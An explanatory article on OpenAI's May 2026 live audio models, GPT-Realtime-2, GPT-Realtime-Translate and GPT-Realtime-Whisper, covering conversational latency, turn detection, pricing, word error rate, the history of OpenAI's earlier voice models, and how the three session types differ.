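# GPT-Realtime-2, GPT-Realtime-Translate and GPT-Realtime-Whisper: OpenAI's live audio models of May 2026

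## How live voice systems work

On 7 May 2026 OpenAI released three models for live audio. GPT-Realtime-2 holds spoken conversations and uses software tools, GPT-Realtime-Translate translates speech into another language as the speaker talks, and GPT-Realtime-Whisper turns live speech into text. OpenAI offers all three to developers through its API, as it announced in *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (2026).

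An API, or application programming interface, lets one program send requests to another. OpenAI's API for live audio, the Realtime API, keeps a connection open while sound travels in both directions. Developers can use it to build voice agents, which are programs that talk with people and can carry out tasks for them, such as rebooking appointments over a clinic's phone line.

### The pause before an answer

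The typical gap between speakers in a conversation is about 200 milliseconds (ms), according to *Timing in turn-taking and its implications for processing models of language* (Levinson and Torreira, 2015). In the conversations it reviews, between 70 and 82% of changes of speaker came within 500 ms. Preparing a single word takes about 600 ms, so a listener must start planning the reply while the other person is still talking.

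The average gap between turns varies with language and method of measurement. *Universals and cultural variation in turn-taking in conversation* (2009) compared ten languages and found that each one's average gap was within 250 ms of the mean across all ten. The review *Human turn-taking development* cites a newer count across 24 languages that gives an average of 59 ms.

Listeners also read meaning into a late reply. According to Levinson and Torreira, they begin to suspect a refusal or a reservation after 600 or 700 ms. Foti and Roberts tested this with recorded phone calls in which one friend asked another for a favour and the other answered "sure". Participants rated the answer less favourably when it came after 700 ms than after 200 ms. Neo, Witkowiak and colleagues (2026) set out to repeat the experiment in *Neural Sensitivity to Conversational Inter‐Speaker Gaps in the Broad Autism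 Phenotype*, using the same recording of "sure" at both delays so that only the timing differed.

A machine that takes a full second to answer therefore takes about five times as long as a typical human partner, and a person's pause starts to sound reluctant well before that. Most of this evidence comes from conversations between people, and callers who know they are talking to a machine may be more patient. Long silences are not always unwelcome either. Templeton, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *Long gaps between turns are awkward for strangers but not for friends*, found that gaps of more than two seconds made strangers feel less connected and friends more so. Developers nonetheless tend to aim for about a second or less. *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (2026) adopts that target based on earlier research in which computer users found shorter delays fluid and longer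 ones disruptive.

### One question, three designs

Suppose a caller asks a clinic's voice agent, "Can you move my appointment to, um... Thursday?" The caller pauses after "um" to check a diary, and sounds unsure about the day. A good receptionist would wait through the pause and might offer another day.

A cascaded system passes this question through three models. A speech-to-text model transcribes the words, a text model writes an answer, and a text-to-speech model reads it aloud. The transcript will probably be "Can you move my appointment to Thursday?", so the doubt in the caller's voice won't reach the text model. ChatGPT's original voice mode used this design. OpenAI gave its average delay as 2.8 seconds with the text model GPT-3.5 and 5.4 seconds with GPT-4. The text model had no access to tone, background noise or the number of people speaking, and the system could not laugh or sing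 in reply.

Newer cascades are much quicker because their stages overlap. The system in *Voice-Light* (2026) starts composing a reply before it has confirmed that the caller has finished speaking. Over 36 turns, the median delay between the last detected speech and the first audio leaving the server was 758 ms. The table compares the stages of the *Voice-Light* system with the time budget in *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale*.

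| Stage of a cascade | *Voice-Light*, measured median | Clinical budget |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding that the turn has ended | 502 ms | 150–300 ms, including speech recognition |
| First word from the text model | 336 ms | about 500 ms |
| First sound from the text-to-speech model | 444 ms | 100–200 ms |
| Delivery to the listener's browser | 95 ms | no figure |

The timings for the measured stages come from only 13 of the turns, and they add up to more than 758 ms because the stages overlap. The largest item, in the first row, is the time spent establishing that the person has stopped talking.

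Other cascades are still slow, especially when they have to use outside software. In *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (2026), one cascade took 10.12 seconds to complete a task, of which 8.78 passed before its first word. On the same kind of task, OpenAI's earlier speech-to-speech model GPT-Realtime took 6.89 seconds and Google's Gemini Live 3.1 took 4.25. Developers who still choose a cascade often want more control. A cascade produces text between its stages, so an application can store the transcript and check a proposed answer against company policy before speaking it. OpenAI's *Voice agents* guide recommends this approach for work that needs approval.

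A speech-to-speech model replaces the chain with one model that takes in and produces audio. According to *A Survey of Full-Duplex Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the most common way to make sound usable by a language model is to convert the sound wave into a series of whole numbers, which the model can predict as it predicts text. Mimi, the converter that the speech model Moshi uses, produces 12.5 frames a second with eight numbers in each, so ten seconds of speech become 1,000 numbers. The first number in each frame mostly represents the content of the speech, and the other seven represent its sound.

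The caller's "um" and doubtful tone can therefore reach the model if the conversion preserves them. Lu and colleagues point out that an earlier generation of converters preserved the content but lost the speaker's identity and intonation, so even a single model may miss the caller's tone.

Many speech-to-speech models are turn-based, meaning they wait until the speaker seems to have finished before answering. ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode was one, and OpenAI acknowledged in *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) that its back-and-forth remained rigid. In the clinic call, a turn-based model may take the pause after "um" for the end of the question and answer half a sentence. Turn-based models can also be slow. *TASTE2* (2026) timed ChatGPT Voice in its mobile app in March 2026, when it was still turn-based. It started to answer 1,056 ms after a four-second input and 2,240 ms after a sixty-second one,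 with an average of 1,370 ms across five lengths.

A full-duplex model can listen and speak at the same time. One example is GPT-Live, which OpenAI released in July 2026. Many times a second, it selects whether to speak, keep listening, pause, interrupt or use a tool. When the caller says "um", such a model can stay silent or murmur "mhmm", then answer after "Thursday" without needing a fixed stretch of silence first.

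Other sources of delay include the network. For *Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation* (2026), the logistics company Freight Technologies measured GPT-Live in simulated price negotiations. By the model's own timestamps, it began to answer 800 ms after the other party finished speaking. The audio's round trip through OpenAI's service added about 1,367 ms, so a person listening would have waited more than two seconds. Published delays are hard to compare because some are measured up to when sound leaves the server and others up to when it reaches the listener.

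A voice system can be both full-duplex and cascaded. In *Voice-Light*, for example, a separate controller can keep listening while the chain of models speaks. People also use the term "full-duplex" loosely. Lu and colleagues credit OpenAI's GPT-4o demonstration of May 2024 with making customers expect full-duplex speech, yet OpenAI now classes the Advanced Voice Mode of that generation as turn-based. Users could interrupt it, but interruption only requires a system to stop talking when it detects a voice. According to the survey, many designs could in principle handle overlapping speech but in practice manage only the kinds of exchange found in their training conversations.

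### Detecting the end of a turn

Turn-based systems rely on voice activity detection (VAD), software that decides when someone has started or stopped speaking. The oldest method treats speech as started when the sound rises above a loudness threshold, and the turn as over when the sound stays below that threshold for long enough. Traditional phone systems waited about 300 ms, which Lu and colleagues judge worked acceptably for short commands and badly for everything else.

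The Realtime API's default method is of the same type. A developer sets the threshold, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the length of silence that ends a turn. The example configuration in OpenAI's *Voice activity detection (VAD)* guide uses 0.5 and 500 ms. With those settings, if the caller pauses for 700 ms to look at the diary, the software ends the turn 500 ms into the pause and the model receives "Can you move my appointment to, um". A setting of 900 ms would keep the sentence whole, but every answer would start 400 ms later.

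No setting avoids this trade-off, because the silence while someone thinks tends to last longer than the silence after someone finishes. Levinson and Torreira cite figures showing that pauses within one person's turn are on average about 140 ms, or roughly 25%, longer than the gaps between speakers. Human listeners cope by using the grammar, intonation and meaning of a sentence to predict when it will end.

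Noise causes other errors in a loudness detector. A slammed door can cross the threshold and count as speech, and the quiet after it then counts as the end of a turn, so the model replies even though nobody has spoken. If the noise comes while the agent is talking, it can cut the agent off. Steady traffic can hide the silence that should have ended the turn. Raising the threshold helps on a noisy street but risks missing a soft voice.

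OpenAI also offers a semantic mode. A classifier, a small model that sorts its input into categories, estimates from the words spoken how likely the speaker is to have finished. The system replies quickly after a complete statement. If the speaker trails off with "uhhm", OpenAI explains, the estimate is low and the system waits longer. Developers can set how eagerly the system responds. This mode should interrupt the speaker less often, but OpenAI warns that it may add delay.

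### Sessions, tokens and connections

A session is one open connection to the Realtime API. OpenAI's *Realtime and audio* guide lists three kinds, for voice agents, translation and transcription. The service sends results as deltas, small pieces of text or audio, as soon as they are ready. A caption can therefore show the first words of a sentence before the speaker has finished it.

A voice model relies on outside software to change a clinic's calendar. It sends a tool call, a request for that software to do something, here with the patient's name and the new date filled in. The developer's software makes the change and returns the result, which the model then speaks. The wait can be long enough that the model needs to fill it with a phrase such as "let me check that", but this filler can delay the task. In *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3*, the voice model Ultravox used such filler in 88% of cases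 and produced its first word after a comparatively quick 3.88 seconds. But it made its tool call only after the filler, so it didn't finish the task until 8.40 seconds, and it often talked over the user.

Models divide text, audio and images into tokens, and OpenAI bills voice-agent sessions by the token. It counts one token for every 100 ms of the user's speech and one for every 50 ms of the model's. A minute of speech is therefore 600 tokens from the user or 1,200 from the model. The model receives the whole conversation again at each turn, so the input grows during the call.

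The context window is the number of tokens a model can take into account. In a model with a 32K window and up to 4,096 tokens for the reply, 28,224 tokens remain for the input. If each side talks half the time, audio alone would fill that space in about half an hour, and instructions, text and tool results would shorten that time. Once the space is full, the service by default drops the oldest messages, which in a long call might include a patient's name. GPT-Realtime-2 has a 128K window.

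Sound can reach a session by three routes:

- **WebRTC** is a set of standards for live audio and video in browsers and mobile apps. OpenAI recommends it in *Realtime API with WebRTC* for software on the user's own device, because performance is more consistent. The connection itself takes care of sending and playing the audio.
- **WebSocket** is a two-way connection that stays open between two programs. It suits a developer's server that already has the audio, for example from a broadcast, and the developer's code must handle the sound piece by piece.
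- **SIP** (Session Initiation Protocol) is a protocol for phone calls over the internet. A provider such as Twilio turns an ordinary call into internet traffic and directs it to OpenAI, which notifies the developer's server. The server accepts or rejects the call, as OpenAI's *Realtime API with SIP* guide explains.

### Word error rate

The usual measure of a transcript is its word error rate. *Qualitative Evaluation of Language Model Rescoring in Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) gives the standard formula:

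$$\text{word error rate} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

Here *S* is the number of substitutions (wrong words), *D* the number of deletions (missing words), *I* the number of insertions (added words) and *N* the number of words in the reference, a correct transcript made by a person. For example, if the reference is "move my appointment to Thursday at four" (seven words) and the machine transcript is "move appointment to Tuesday at about four", the machine has dropped "my", replaced "Thursday" with "Tuesday" and added "about". The rate is (1 + 1 + 1) / 7, or about 43%.

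Word error rate can exceed 100% because inserted words count as errors but don't add to the number of words spoken, which is the denominator. If a caller says only "yes" and the transcript reads "yes I guess so", the three inserted words divided by the one spoken word give a rate of 300%.

Word error rate counts every error equally, even though some errors do more harm than others. Suppose the caller says "my code is four one seven two". The transcript "the code's four one seven two" has three errors, a rate of 43%, but does no harm. The transcript "my code is four one seven three" has only one error, a rate of 14%, but opens the wrong record. *Speech LLMs are Contextual Reasoning Transcribers* (2026) therefore relies mainly on an entity error rate, which covers only key items, such as personal names and medical terms, and counts an item as correct only if every word in it is right. If the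 code is the key item, the entity error rate is 0% for the first transcript and 100% for the second.

In tests of dictation software, such errors had little effect on the overall score. Names made up 183 of the 10,776 words in the English recordings used in *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026). Without its custom vocabulary, the speech recogniser Deepgram got names right 9.7 percentage points less often than other words, but this added only about 0.2 percentage points to its word error rate.

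For a speech-to-speech model, the transcript is also weak evidence of how the model interpreted the speech. The Realtime API transcribes the user's speech with a separate recognition model, and OpenAI advises developers to treat the text as a rough guide. The transcript of the clinic call could read "Tuesday" while the voice agent correctly books Thursday, or it could correctly read "Thursday" while the agent books Tuesday.

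## OpenAI's voice models from October 2024 to February 2026

OpenAI's work on speech began with a transcription model that it released for free in 2022. Newer models have since overtaken every speech system it released between then and February 2026, so the older systems' scores, prices and limits are now only of historical interest.

### Whisper and the first ChatGPT voice feature

On 21 September 2022 OpenAI released Whisper, a speech-to-text model that anyone could download and run. OpenAI trained it on 680,000 hours of audio from the web, about a third of it not in English, according to *Introducing Whisper* (2022). Models that specialised in LibriSpeech, a well-known speech recognition test, beat Whisper on that test, but Whisper made half as many errors as they did across a wide range of other recordings.

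The accompanying paper, *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (2022), compared Whisper with professional transcribers on 25 English recordings, including phone calls and meetings. Transcribers working without software had an error rate only a fraction of a percentage point lower than Whisper's. In other languages, the word error rate halved for every sixteenfold increase in a language's training audio.

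Whisper was poorly suited to live speech because it processed audio in 30-second pieces. To transcribe a longer recording, software fed it one piece after another and used the model's predicted timestamps to decide where the next should start. A mistake in one piece could therefore cause errors in the next. The model also sometimes repeated itself in a loop, skipped the first few words or failed to detect when nobody was speaking. Workarounds for these faults reduced the average word error rate on seven collections of long recordings from 11.0% to 10.0%.

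OpenAI announced spoken conversations in ChatGPT on 25 September 2023, for paying subscribers using its phone apps. Whisper transcribed the user's words, and a new text-to-speech model read out the reply in one of five voices created with professional actors. The text-to-speech model could produce a realistic voice from a few seconds of someone's speech. OpenAI's *ChatGPT can now see, hear, and speak* (2023) gives the risk of impersonation and fraud as the reason for limiting the model to voice chat and a few partners, such as Spotify.

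This first voice feature was a cascade, so it had long delays and lost tone of voice. GPT-4o, which OpenAI announced on 13 May 2024, handled text, images and sound in one model. OpenAI said it responded to audio in 320 ms on average and 232 ms at its fastest. Users of the finished product waited longer, averaging more than a second in the *TASTE2* timings of March 2026. OpenAI held back GPT-4o's audio features at first, saying it needed more time for infrastructure, usability and safety.

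### The Realtime API beta

On 1 October 2024, OpenAI made the new design available to all paying developers through the public beta of its Realtime API. Developers no longer had to assemble a cascade themselves. They could use a single WebSocket connection to reach gpt-4o-realtime-preview, a version of GPT-4o that could make tool calls and speak in six preset voices. The API handled interruptions automatically.

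OpenAI's *Introducing the Realtime API* (2024) lists the beta's launch price as $100 per million audio input tokens and $200 per million audio output tokens, or about 6 cents per minute of the user's speech and 24 cents per minute of the model's. On 30 October 2024, OpenAI introduced a discount for cached input, meaning earlier parts of a conversation that the service processes again. It added WebRTC connections on 17 December, according to its *Changelog*. Even customers in the highest usage tier could run only about 100 sessions at once until OpenAI lifted the cap on 3 February 2025.

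The model could also end up answering only in text if a session began with a very large amount of text. OpenAI staff acknowledged this in *AMA on the 17th of December with OpenAI's API Team*, a question-and-answer session on the company's forum, and suggested putting audio into the user's latest turns to restore speech. They had also been working on a fault that cut audio short.

Even after the move to a single model, the voice model still had to wait for a separate turn detector before speaking. In *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI*, OpenAI engineers Uberti and Malkani (2026) blame this detector for both interruptions and slow replies. The later models in this series also relied on a separate detector.

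### The transcription models of March 2025

OpenAI's next audio release, on 20 March 2025, was for developers who still preferred a cascade. It included two speech-to-text models, gpt-4o-transcribe and the smaller gpt-4o-mini-transcribe, and a text-to-speech model, gpt-4o-mini-tts. Developers could now tell the text-to-speech model how to talk, for example like "a sympathetic customer service agent".

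Both transcription models had lower word error rates than Whisper v2 and v3 on FLEURS, a set of recordings in more than 100 languages. OpenAI's *Introducing next-generation audio models in the API* (2025) attributes the gain to extra training on varied audio and to reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for better output. OpenAI still recommended the speech-to-speech models in the Realtime API for conversations that needed the shortest delay.

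Speech recognisers sometimes "hallucinate" words when the audio contains only noise or silence, and the new models did this less often but still did it. Salama (2025), in *Updates for developers building with voice*, reported results for a newer version of gpt-4o-mini-transcribe, released that December. In an internal test with background noise and stretches of silence, it produced about 90% fewer hallucinations than Whisper's second version and about 70% fewer than the earlier GPT-4o transcription models. These figures imply that the earlier models had already eliminated roughly two-thirds of Whisper's hallucinations. By 13 January 2026 OpenAI was recommending the small model over the large one. It has since scheduled both, along with the API version of Whisper, for shutdown in February 2027.

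### gpt-realtime and general availability

On 28 August 2025 OpenAI declared the Realtime API generally available, meaning ready for use in commercial products, and released a speech-to-speech model called gpt-realtime. The beta interface stayed online until 12 May 2026.

OpenAI worked with customers to train gpt-realtime for tasks such as customer support and education. Developers control a voice agent through written instructions, and the new model was meant to follow even minor ones. It could read a legal disclaimer word for word, repeat a string of letters and digits, or change language in the middle of a sentence. Developers could also tell it how to speak, for example "empathetically in a French accent". OpenAI released it with two new voices, Marin and Cedar, and updated the eight existing ones.

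OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-realtime and Realtime API updates for production voice agents* (2025) compares the model with its predecessor of December 2024 on three tests:

| Test | What it covers | December 2024 model | gpt-realtime, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big Bench Audio | Hard reasoning questions, asked aloud | 65.6% | 82.8% |
| MultiChallenge, audio version | Following instructions and keeping track of details over several turns | 20.6% | 30.5% |
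| ComplexFuncBench, audio version | Choosing and filling in tool calls, including tasks with several steps | 49.7% | 66.5% |

The gains were large, but gpt-realtime still failed more than two-thirds of the MultiChallenge test and a third of the tool-calling test. OpenAI made the audio for both tests by converting written prompts into speech, so the results provide little evidence of how the model handles noisy phone calls. The comparison also left out an update to gpt-4o-realtime-preview that OpenAI had released on 3 June 2025, so some of the improvement over the December model may have come before gpt-realtime.

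How well gpt-realtime followed instructions also depended on their wording. In *Introducing gpt-realtime*, Willison (2025) highlighted some surprising advice from OpenAI's guidance. Replacing "inaudible" with "unintelligible" in the instructions had improved the model's handling of noisy input. A rule written as "IF x > 3 THEN ESCALATE" worked less well than the same rule in words.

**Tool calls.** OpenAI worked on getting the model to choose relevant tools, call them at the right moment and fill in the right details. Tool calls also became asynchronous, so the model could continue the conversation while it waited for a slow result. In *OpenAI Realtime API*, a developer's review for the German technology site heise, Obert suggests the model might say "I'm still waiting for the result" in the meantime. A separate timeout could prompt it to ask "Are you still there?" when the user went quiet.

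**Remote tool servers.** The API gained support for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to outside tools. Previously, developers had to write code for each tool call. With MCP, they supplied a server's address and the API handled calls to its tools. OpenAI's sample configuration connected a voice agent to the payments company Stripe and set the approval requirement to "never". This saves time but removes a chance for someone to catch a misheard amount. The API still had no built-in web search or code execution tool, as Obert noted, so developers had to add their own.

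**Images.** Users could now send gpt-realtime a photo or screenshot and ask it to read the text in the image. The app determined which images to share and when, and added each one to the conversation like a message. In October 2024, OpenAI had said it planned to add both vision and video, but gpt-realtime did not accept video.

**Phone calls.** SIP support let developers connect the API directly to the public phone network and office phone systems. During the beta, they had relied on an integration with Twilio's voice service. On 20 November 2025, OpenAI added key-press detection, which lets callers type an account number instead of saying it.

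OpenAI priced gpt-realtime at $32 per million audio input tokens and $64 per million output tokens, 20% less than the preview model's price at the time and 68% less than the price at the beta's launch. At the new rates, a minute of the user's speech cost about 2 cents and a minute of the model's about 8 cents, not counting the repeated conversation history.

OpenAI's *gpt-realtime* page lists a context window of 32,000 tokens, a maximum output of 4,096 tokens and a knowledge cutoff of 1 October 2023. Willison pointed out that all three were the same as for the preview model. At the API's rate of 1,200 tokens per minute of generated speech, the output maximum limited a single answer to about three and a half minutes.

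The old knowledge cutoff also puzzled Willison. He had expected gpt-realtime to be related to GPT-5, the text model that OpenAI had released three weeks earlier with training data up to September 2024. Peter Bakkum of OpenAI told him that gpt-realtime was "not really 4o or 5" because its mix of training data was so specific.

A cheaper version, gpt-realtime-mini, followed on 6 October 2025 at $10 per million audio input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, with the same context and output limits. Salama reported that the update of 15 December raised its accuracy on internal tests by 18.6 percentage points in following instructions and by 12.9 points in tool calling. He still recommended the full-size model where accuracy justified the cost.

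### GPT-Realtime-1.5

OpenAI released GPT-Realtime-1.5 on 23 February 2026. In a post included in Neowin's *OpenAI's latest GPT-5.3-Codex and audio models now on Microsoft Foundry*, the company promised "more reliable instruction following, tool calling, and multilingual accuracy". The announcement on its developer forum, *gpt-realtime-1.5 is live in Realtime API*, reported gains of 5% on Big Bench Audio, 10.23% in transcribing letters and digits, and 7% in following instructions. Prices stayed the same.

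OpenAI measured these gains in internal testing, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI ships API upgrades targeting voice reliability and agent speed for developers*. The forum announcement did not include the underlying scores or specify whether the gains were in percentage points, so they are hard to compare with the results for gpt-realtime. It also included favourable reports from two customers, one of which, Genspark, said that errors in its phone calls had halved.

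Developers who replied in February and March 2026 largely agreed that the new model handled numbers and tool calls better, but several disliked its voice. Users working in Dutch, Hebrew and Japanese complained of flat or foreign-sounding speech, and some went back to gpt-realtime. Two noticed that the new model said the word "laugh" when told to laugh, whereas the old one had laughed. One company that trained hotel receptionists with simulated guests found that the accents and emotions it relied on had almost disappeared.

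The best evidence came from a French call centre, where a voice agent spoke to customers who had been waiting in a queue. Its developer assigned calls at random to the two models, with identical instructions and tools:

| Model | Calls | Customers who hung up on the agent | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-realtime | 716 | 74 | 10.3% |
| GPT-Realtime-1.5 | 507 | 78 | 15.4% |

A difference that large would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.008). After listening to some of the recordings, the developer blamed the less natural intonation. The test can't confirm that explanation, because the instructions were written for the older model. Another developer in the same discussion had to revise their instructions because GPT-Realtime-1.5 talked more about the actions it was taking. Still, the result shows that a model can do worse with a company's customers despite improving on the company's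 benchmarks.

### Remaining limits in early 2026

Voice models still reasoned less well than OpenAI's text models. OpenAI released GPT-5 to developers on 7 August 2025 but took another nine months to release what it called its first voice model with "GPT‑5‑class reasoning". By then its newest text model was GPT-5.5. ChatGPT's voice feature had a similar gap, which OpenAI addressed in July 2026 by routing voice queries to its latest text models (Axios, *OpenAI bets voice will become AI's primary interface with new models*, 2026).

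GPT-Realtime-1.5 kept the 32,000-token context window. One developer on the forum had instructions of about 20,000 tokens, which left about 12,000 for the conversation. That was enough for about 13 minutes of audio if both sides talked equally, and less once the service reserved tokens for the next reply. Engineers had to build manual resets to stop long sessions from failing, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Introduces Realtime Voice AI for Translation, Transcription, and Task Handling*. Salama had also said that voice apps tended to break down in long conversations, during silences, and on tasks that required precise use of tools.

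Tool calls could still leave the caller in silence. Asynchronous calls let gpt-realtime keep talking, but developers had to guide when it mentioned what it was doing, and GPT-Realtime-1.5 could announce too much. GPT-Realtime-2 introduced preambles to fill the silence, which Notebookcheck called "dead air" in its coverage of the feature.

Names and numbers also remained a weak point. Developers whose callers read out order codes welcomed the reported 10% gain in transcribing letters and digits, but one team working in Japanese measured a 10% drop in accuracy on its own automated tests. The team thought it could probably fix this by rewriting its instructions. When OpenAI introduced GPT-Realtime-2 in May 2026, it listed better retention of proper nouns and healthcare terms among the improvements.

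## The announcement of 7 May 2026 and its three kinds of session

The release of 7 May was for developers, who could connect to the three models through the Realtime API or try them first in the Playground, OpenAI's web page for testing models. OpenAI also supplied a ready-made prompt that developers could open in Codex, its coding agent, to add GPT-Realtime-2 to an existing app or start a new one. The announcement page had a time-limited demo of GPT-Realtime-2. One suggested request was to repeat back the order number "Orbit-742Q", the kind of mix of letters and digits that earlier models had handled poorly.

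The API is a paid service, and at least one of the models is unavailable to free accounts. OpenAI's *gpt-realtime-translate* page lists limits by usage tier, from 50 minutes of audio per minute in the lowest paid tier to 850 in the highest. Since a live stream produces one minute of audio per minute, these limits allow about 50 and 850 simultaneous streams.

ChatGPT's voice feature did not change that day. Latent Space's *GPT-Realtime-2, -Translate, and -Whisper* (2026) quotes OpenAI's message to people waiting for an upgrade: "Stay tuned, we're cooking". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company was working on improvements to ChatGPT voice. These improvements arrived in July with GPT-Live.

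### Release on Microsoft Azure

Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through its cloud service, Azure. It announced all three on 7 May in a blog post by Moneypenny (2026), *A New Chapter for Realtime AI*. It is less certain when customers could first use them. Azure's catalogue labels each model "2026-05-07", but that is a version number and may not match the date Microsoft added the model.

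One customer complained in a comment on Microsoft's post that the new models were missing from their subscription. The list Azure returned to them contained nothing newer than GPT-Realtime-1.5. It also shows that the date Azure creates an entry for a model can differ from the date in the model's version number. Azure created its entry for one version of gpt-realtime-mini on 11 December 2025, four days before the version date. Microsoft's release notes, *What's new*, mention the translation and transcription models under May 2026 without giving a day.

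The models' status on Azure also differed. Microsoft's *gpt-realtime-2* page lists the model as a preview, available in six regions, with four levels of reasoning effort compared with OpenAI's five. The catalogue pages for *gpt-realtime-translate* and *gpt-realtime-whisper* list them as generally available, but in only three regions: Canada Central, France Central and India South.

### Voice-to-action, systems-to-voice and voice-to-voice

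OpenAI described three ways in which developers were using voice.

In voice-to-action, a person says what they want and the software does it. The property site Zillow was building an assistant that could take one spoken request, search for homes within the buyer's budget and away from busy streets, and then schedule a Saturday tour of a home it found.

Systems-to-voice starts with the software. In OpenAI's example, a travel app tells a passenger that their inbound flight is late but they can still make the connection. It then gives the new gate and the fastest route through the terminal, and says the passenger's bag should transfer too.

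In voice-to-voice use, a model helps a live conversation continue across languages or tasks. Deutsche Telekom was building a support service in which customers could speak their preferred language while a model translated.

Zillow and Deutsche Telekom were still planning or testing their services, and the travel app was hypothetical. The travel company Priceline was working towards combining all three uses, so that travellers could search for flights by voice, change a hotel booking after a delay and have conversations translated at their destination.

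The three uses do not match the three models one to one. All three models take in speech and two of them produce it, so they do not fit the simplification Latent Space suggested, "voice-in, voice-out, and voice-to-voice". GPT-Realtime-2 is the natural choice for both voice-to-action and systems-to-voice. GPT-Realtime-Translate handles conversations between people who speak different languages. GPT-Realtime-Whisper produces only text, so it supports all three uses, for example by supplying captions or notes.

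Some systems-to-voice apps may not need a live model. OpenAI recommends ordinary requests, with no open session, for generating speech outside a live exchange. If the travel app only reads out an alert, it can use a text-to-speech model. A live session becomes useful when the passenger replies with a question, such as "Do I have time to eat?"

### Why there are three models

The right output depends on the model's role. If someone phones a shop and asks in Spanish when it closes, a voice agent should look up the opening hours and answer, an interpreter should translate the question into English for the shop assistant to answer, and a transcriber should write down the Spanish words. A model that has learned to answer questions may answer one that it should only have translated.

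The roles also differ in timing. A voice agent normally has to hear the whole question before it can answer. GPT-Realtime-Translate starts while the speaker is still talking, so that the audience doesn't have to wait in silence for the speech to end and then sit through the translation. It can't start immediately, because the meaning of a sentence may depend on a word near its end. In OpenAI's demonstration, the model waited until it had heard enough to translate meaningfully, according to heise online's *OpenAI*. A transcriber can start almost immediately, although waiting for more context can improve the transcript, and GPT-Realtime-Whisper lets developers choose how long it waits.

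GPT-Realtime-Translate does a narrower job than GPT-Realtime-2 and needs fewer capabilities. Its context window is 16,000 tokens, an eighth of GPT-Realtime-2's, and it cannot make tool calls. OpenAI bills GPT-Realtime-Translate and GPT-Realtime-Whisper by the minute, which makes their cost easier to predict than a voice agent's.

A developer could still use a single model by instructing GPT-Realtime-2 to act as an interpreter, and that might be good enough for a short exchange at a hotel desk. But a voice-agent session works in turns, so the listener would usually hear the translation only after the speaker had stopped.

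### The three sessions compared

Each model has its own kind of session. An endpoint is the address to which the developer's software connects.

| | Voice agent | Translation | Transcription |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model at launch | GPT-Realtime-2 | GPT-Realtime-Translate | GPT-Realtime-Whisper |
| Endpoint | `/v1/realtime` | `/v1/realtime/translations` | `/v1/realtime`, with the session type set to "transcription" |
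| What starts the output | The end of the user's turn, or a command from the application | The incoming audio | The incoming audio, but the application must end each turn to get a final transcript |
| Tool calls | Yes | No | No |
| What comes out | Speech, text and tool calls | Translated speech, with text in both languages | Text in the language spoken |

In a voice-agent session, the application can send the `response.create` command to make the model speak, for instance to greet a caller who has not spoken yet. Translation sessions do not use this command. OpenAI's *Realtime translation* guide tells developers to keep sending audio, including the silence between phrases, and to play the translation as it arrives. When the speaker has finished, the application should ask the service to close the session and wait for confirmation. If it disconnects before then, listeners may lose the last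 words of the translation.

Transcription sessions leave more work to the application. GPT-Realtime-Whisper does not support voice activity detection, according to OpenAI's *Client Secrets* reference page, so the application has to decide where each turn ends. Text still appears as the person speaks, which is enough for captions, but the final version of each turn comes only after the application has marked its end.

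OpenAI's documentation gives two different addresses for transcription. The changelog entry for 7 May lists a separate endpoint, `/v1/realtime/transcription_sessions`. In a later version of OpenAI's *Realtime transcription* guide, written for a newer model, servers connect to `/v1/realtime?intent=transcription` and leave the model's name out of the address. If a developer includes the name, OpenAI opens a conversation session, which rejects the transcription settings.

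### A multilingual support line

Take a phone company whose customers speak Spanish and whose support staff speak English. A customer calls about a bill that looks too high.

Software answers the call first. For this, the developer would choose a voice-agent session, because the model has to understand the complaint, fetch the bill with a tool call and explain it. GPT-Realtime-2 can hold the conversation in the customer's Spanish, so the developer doesn't need a translation session. The call can reach the model directly through a SIP phone connection.

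The customer then disputes a charge and asks for a person. Two people are now talking, so the developer opens two translation sessions, one for the customer's Spanish into English and one for the employee's English into Spanish. OpenAI advises keeping the two voices on separate audio tracks, because mixing them makes it harder to tell who is speaking and to handle overlapping speech. The developer may also have to move the call's audio from SIP to WebSocket, because OpenAI warns that SIP may not work with every translation or transcription model.

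Neither translation session can look up the disputed charge. The employee has to do that, or the developer can pass the translated text to another model with access to the billing system.

A supervisor who wants to follow the call can read the text that the translation sessions already produce. A separate transcription session makes more sense when the customer and the employee both speak English, so no translation is running. If the company only wants a record afterwards, it can skip the live session and send the recording to one of OpenAI's file transcription models. OpenAI also recommends those models when the transcript has to show who said what. The *Realtime transcription* guide describes GPT-Realtime-Whisper as an alternative for live work, "not a blanket replacement for every transcription model".

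This design has two limits that a developer would want to check early. First, GPT-Realtime-Translate translates speech from more than 70 languages but into only 13, so the employee could understand some customers' complaints but those customers could not hear the reply in their own language. Second, each translated call uses two continuous streams, so an account in the lowest paid tier could handle about 25 such calls at once. Adding a French-speaking technician to a call would raise the number of streams from two to six, because each of the three people's speech would need to be translated into two languages.

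### The Realtime API had already left beta

OpenAI declared the Realtime API generally available in August 2025, as Obert reported, and its May 2026 announcement said only that the new models were available in the API. Several outlets wrongly reported that the API left beta on 7 May. Notebookcheck's *OpenAI launches three new real-time audio API models* called the release the API's "exit from beta" and said that it made the API generally available for the first time. Mobaxterm's *OpenAI Unveils Three New Audio Models for Real-Time Voice* (2026) made the same claim. heise online correctly dated the general release to 2025.

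The retirement of old beta products may have contributed to the mistake. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, the company shut down the gpt-4o-realtime-preview models on 7 May 2026, the same day it released the new models. It removed the beta interface, the older set of commands for using the API, on 12 May. OpenAI had given notice of both in September 2025, but some developers had the dates wrong. In *OpenAI Realtime Beta Disappears May 7*, posted five days before the launch, FlareCanary (2026) expected the interface to be removed on launch day. A reporter who saw that "the beta" was ending that week could easily have concluded that the API was only then leaving beta.

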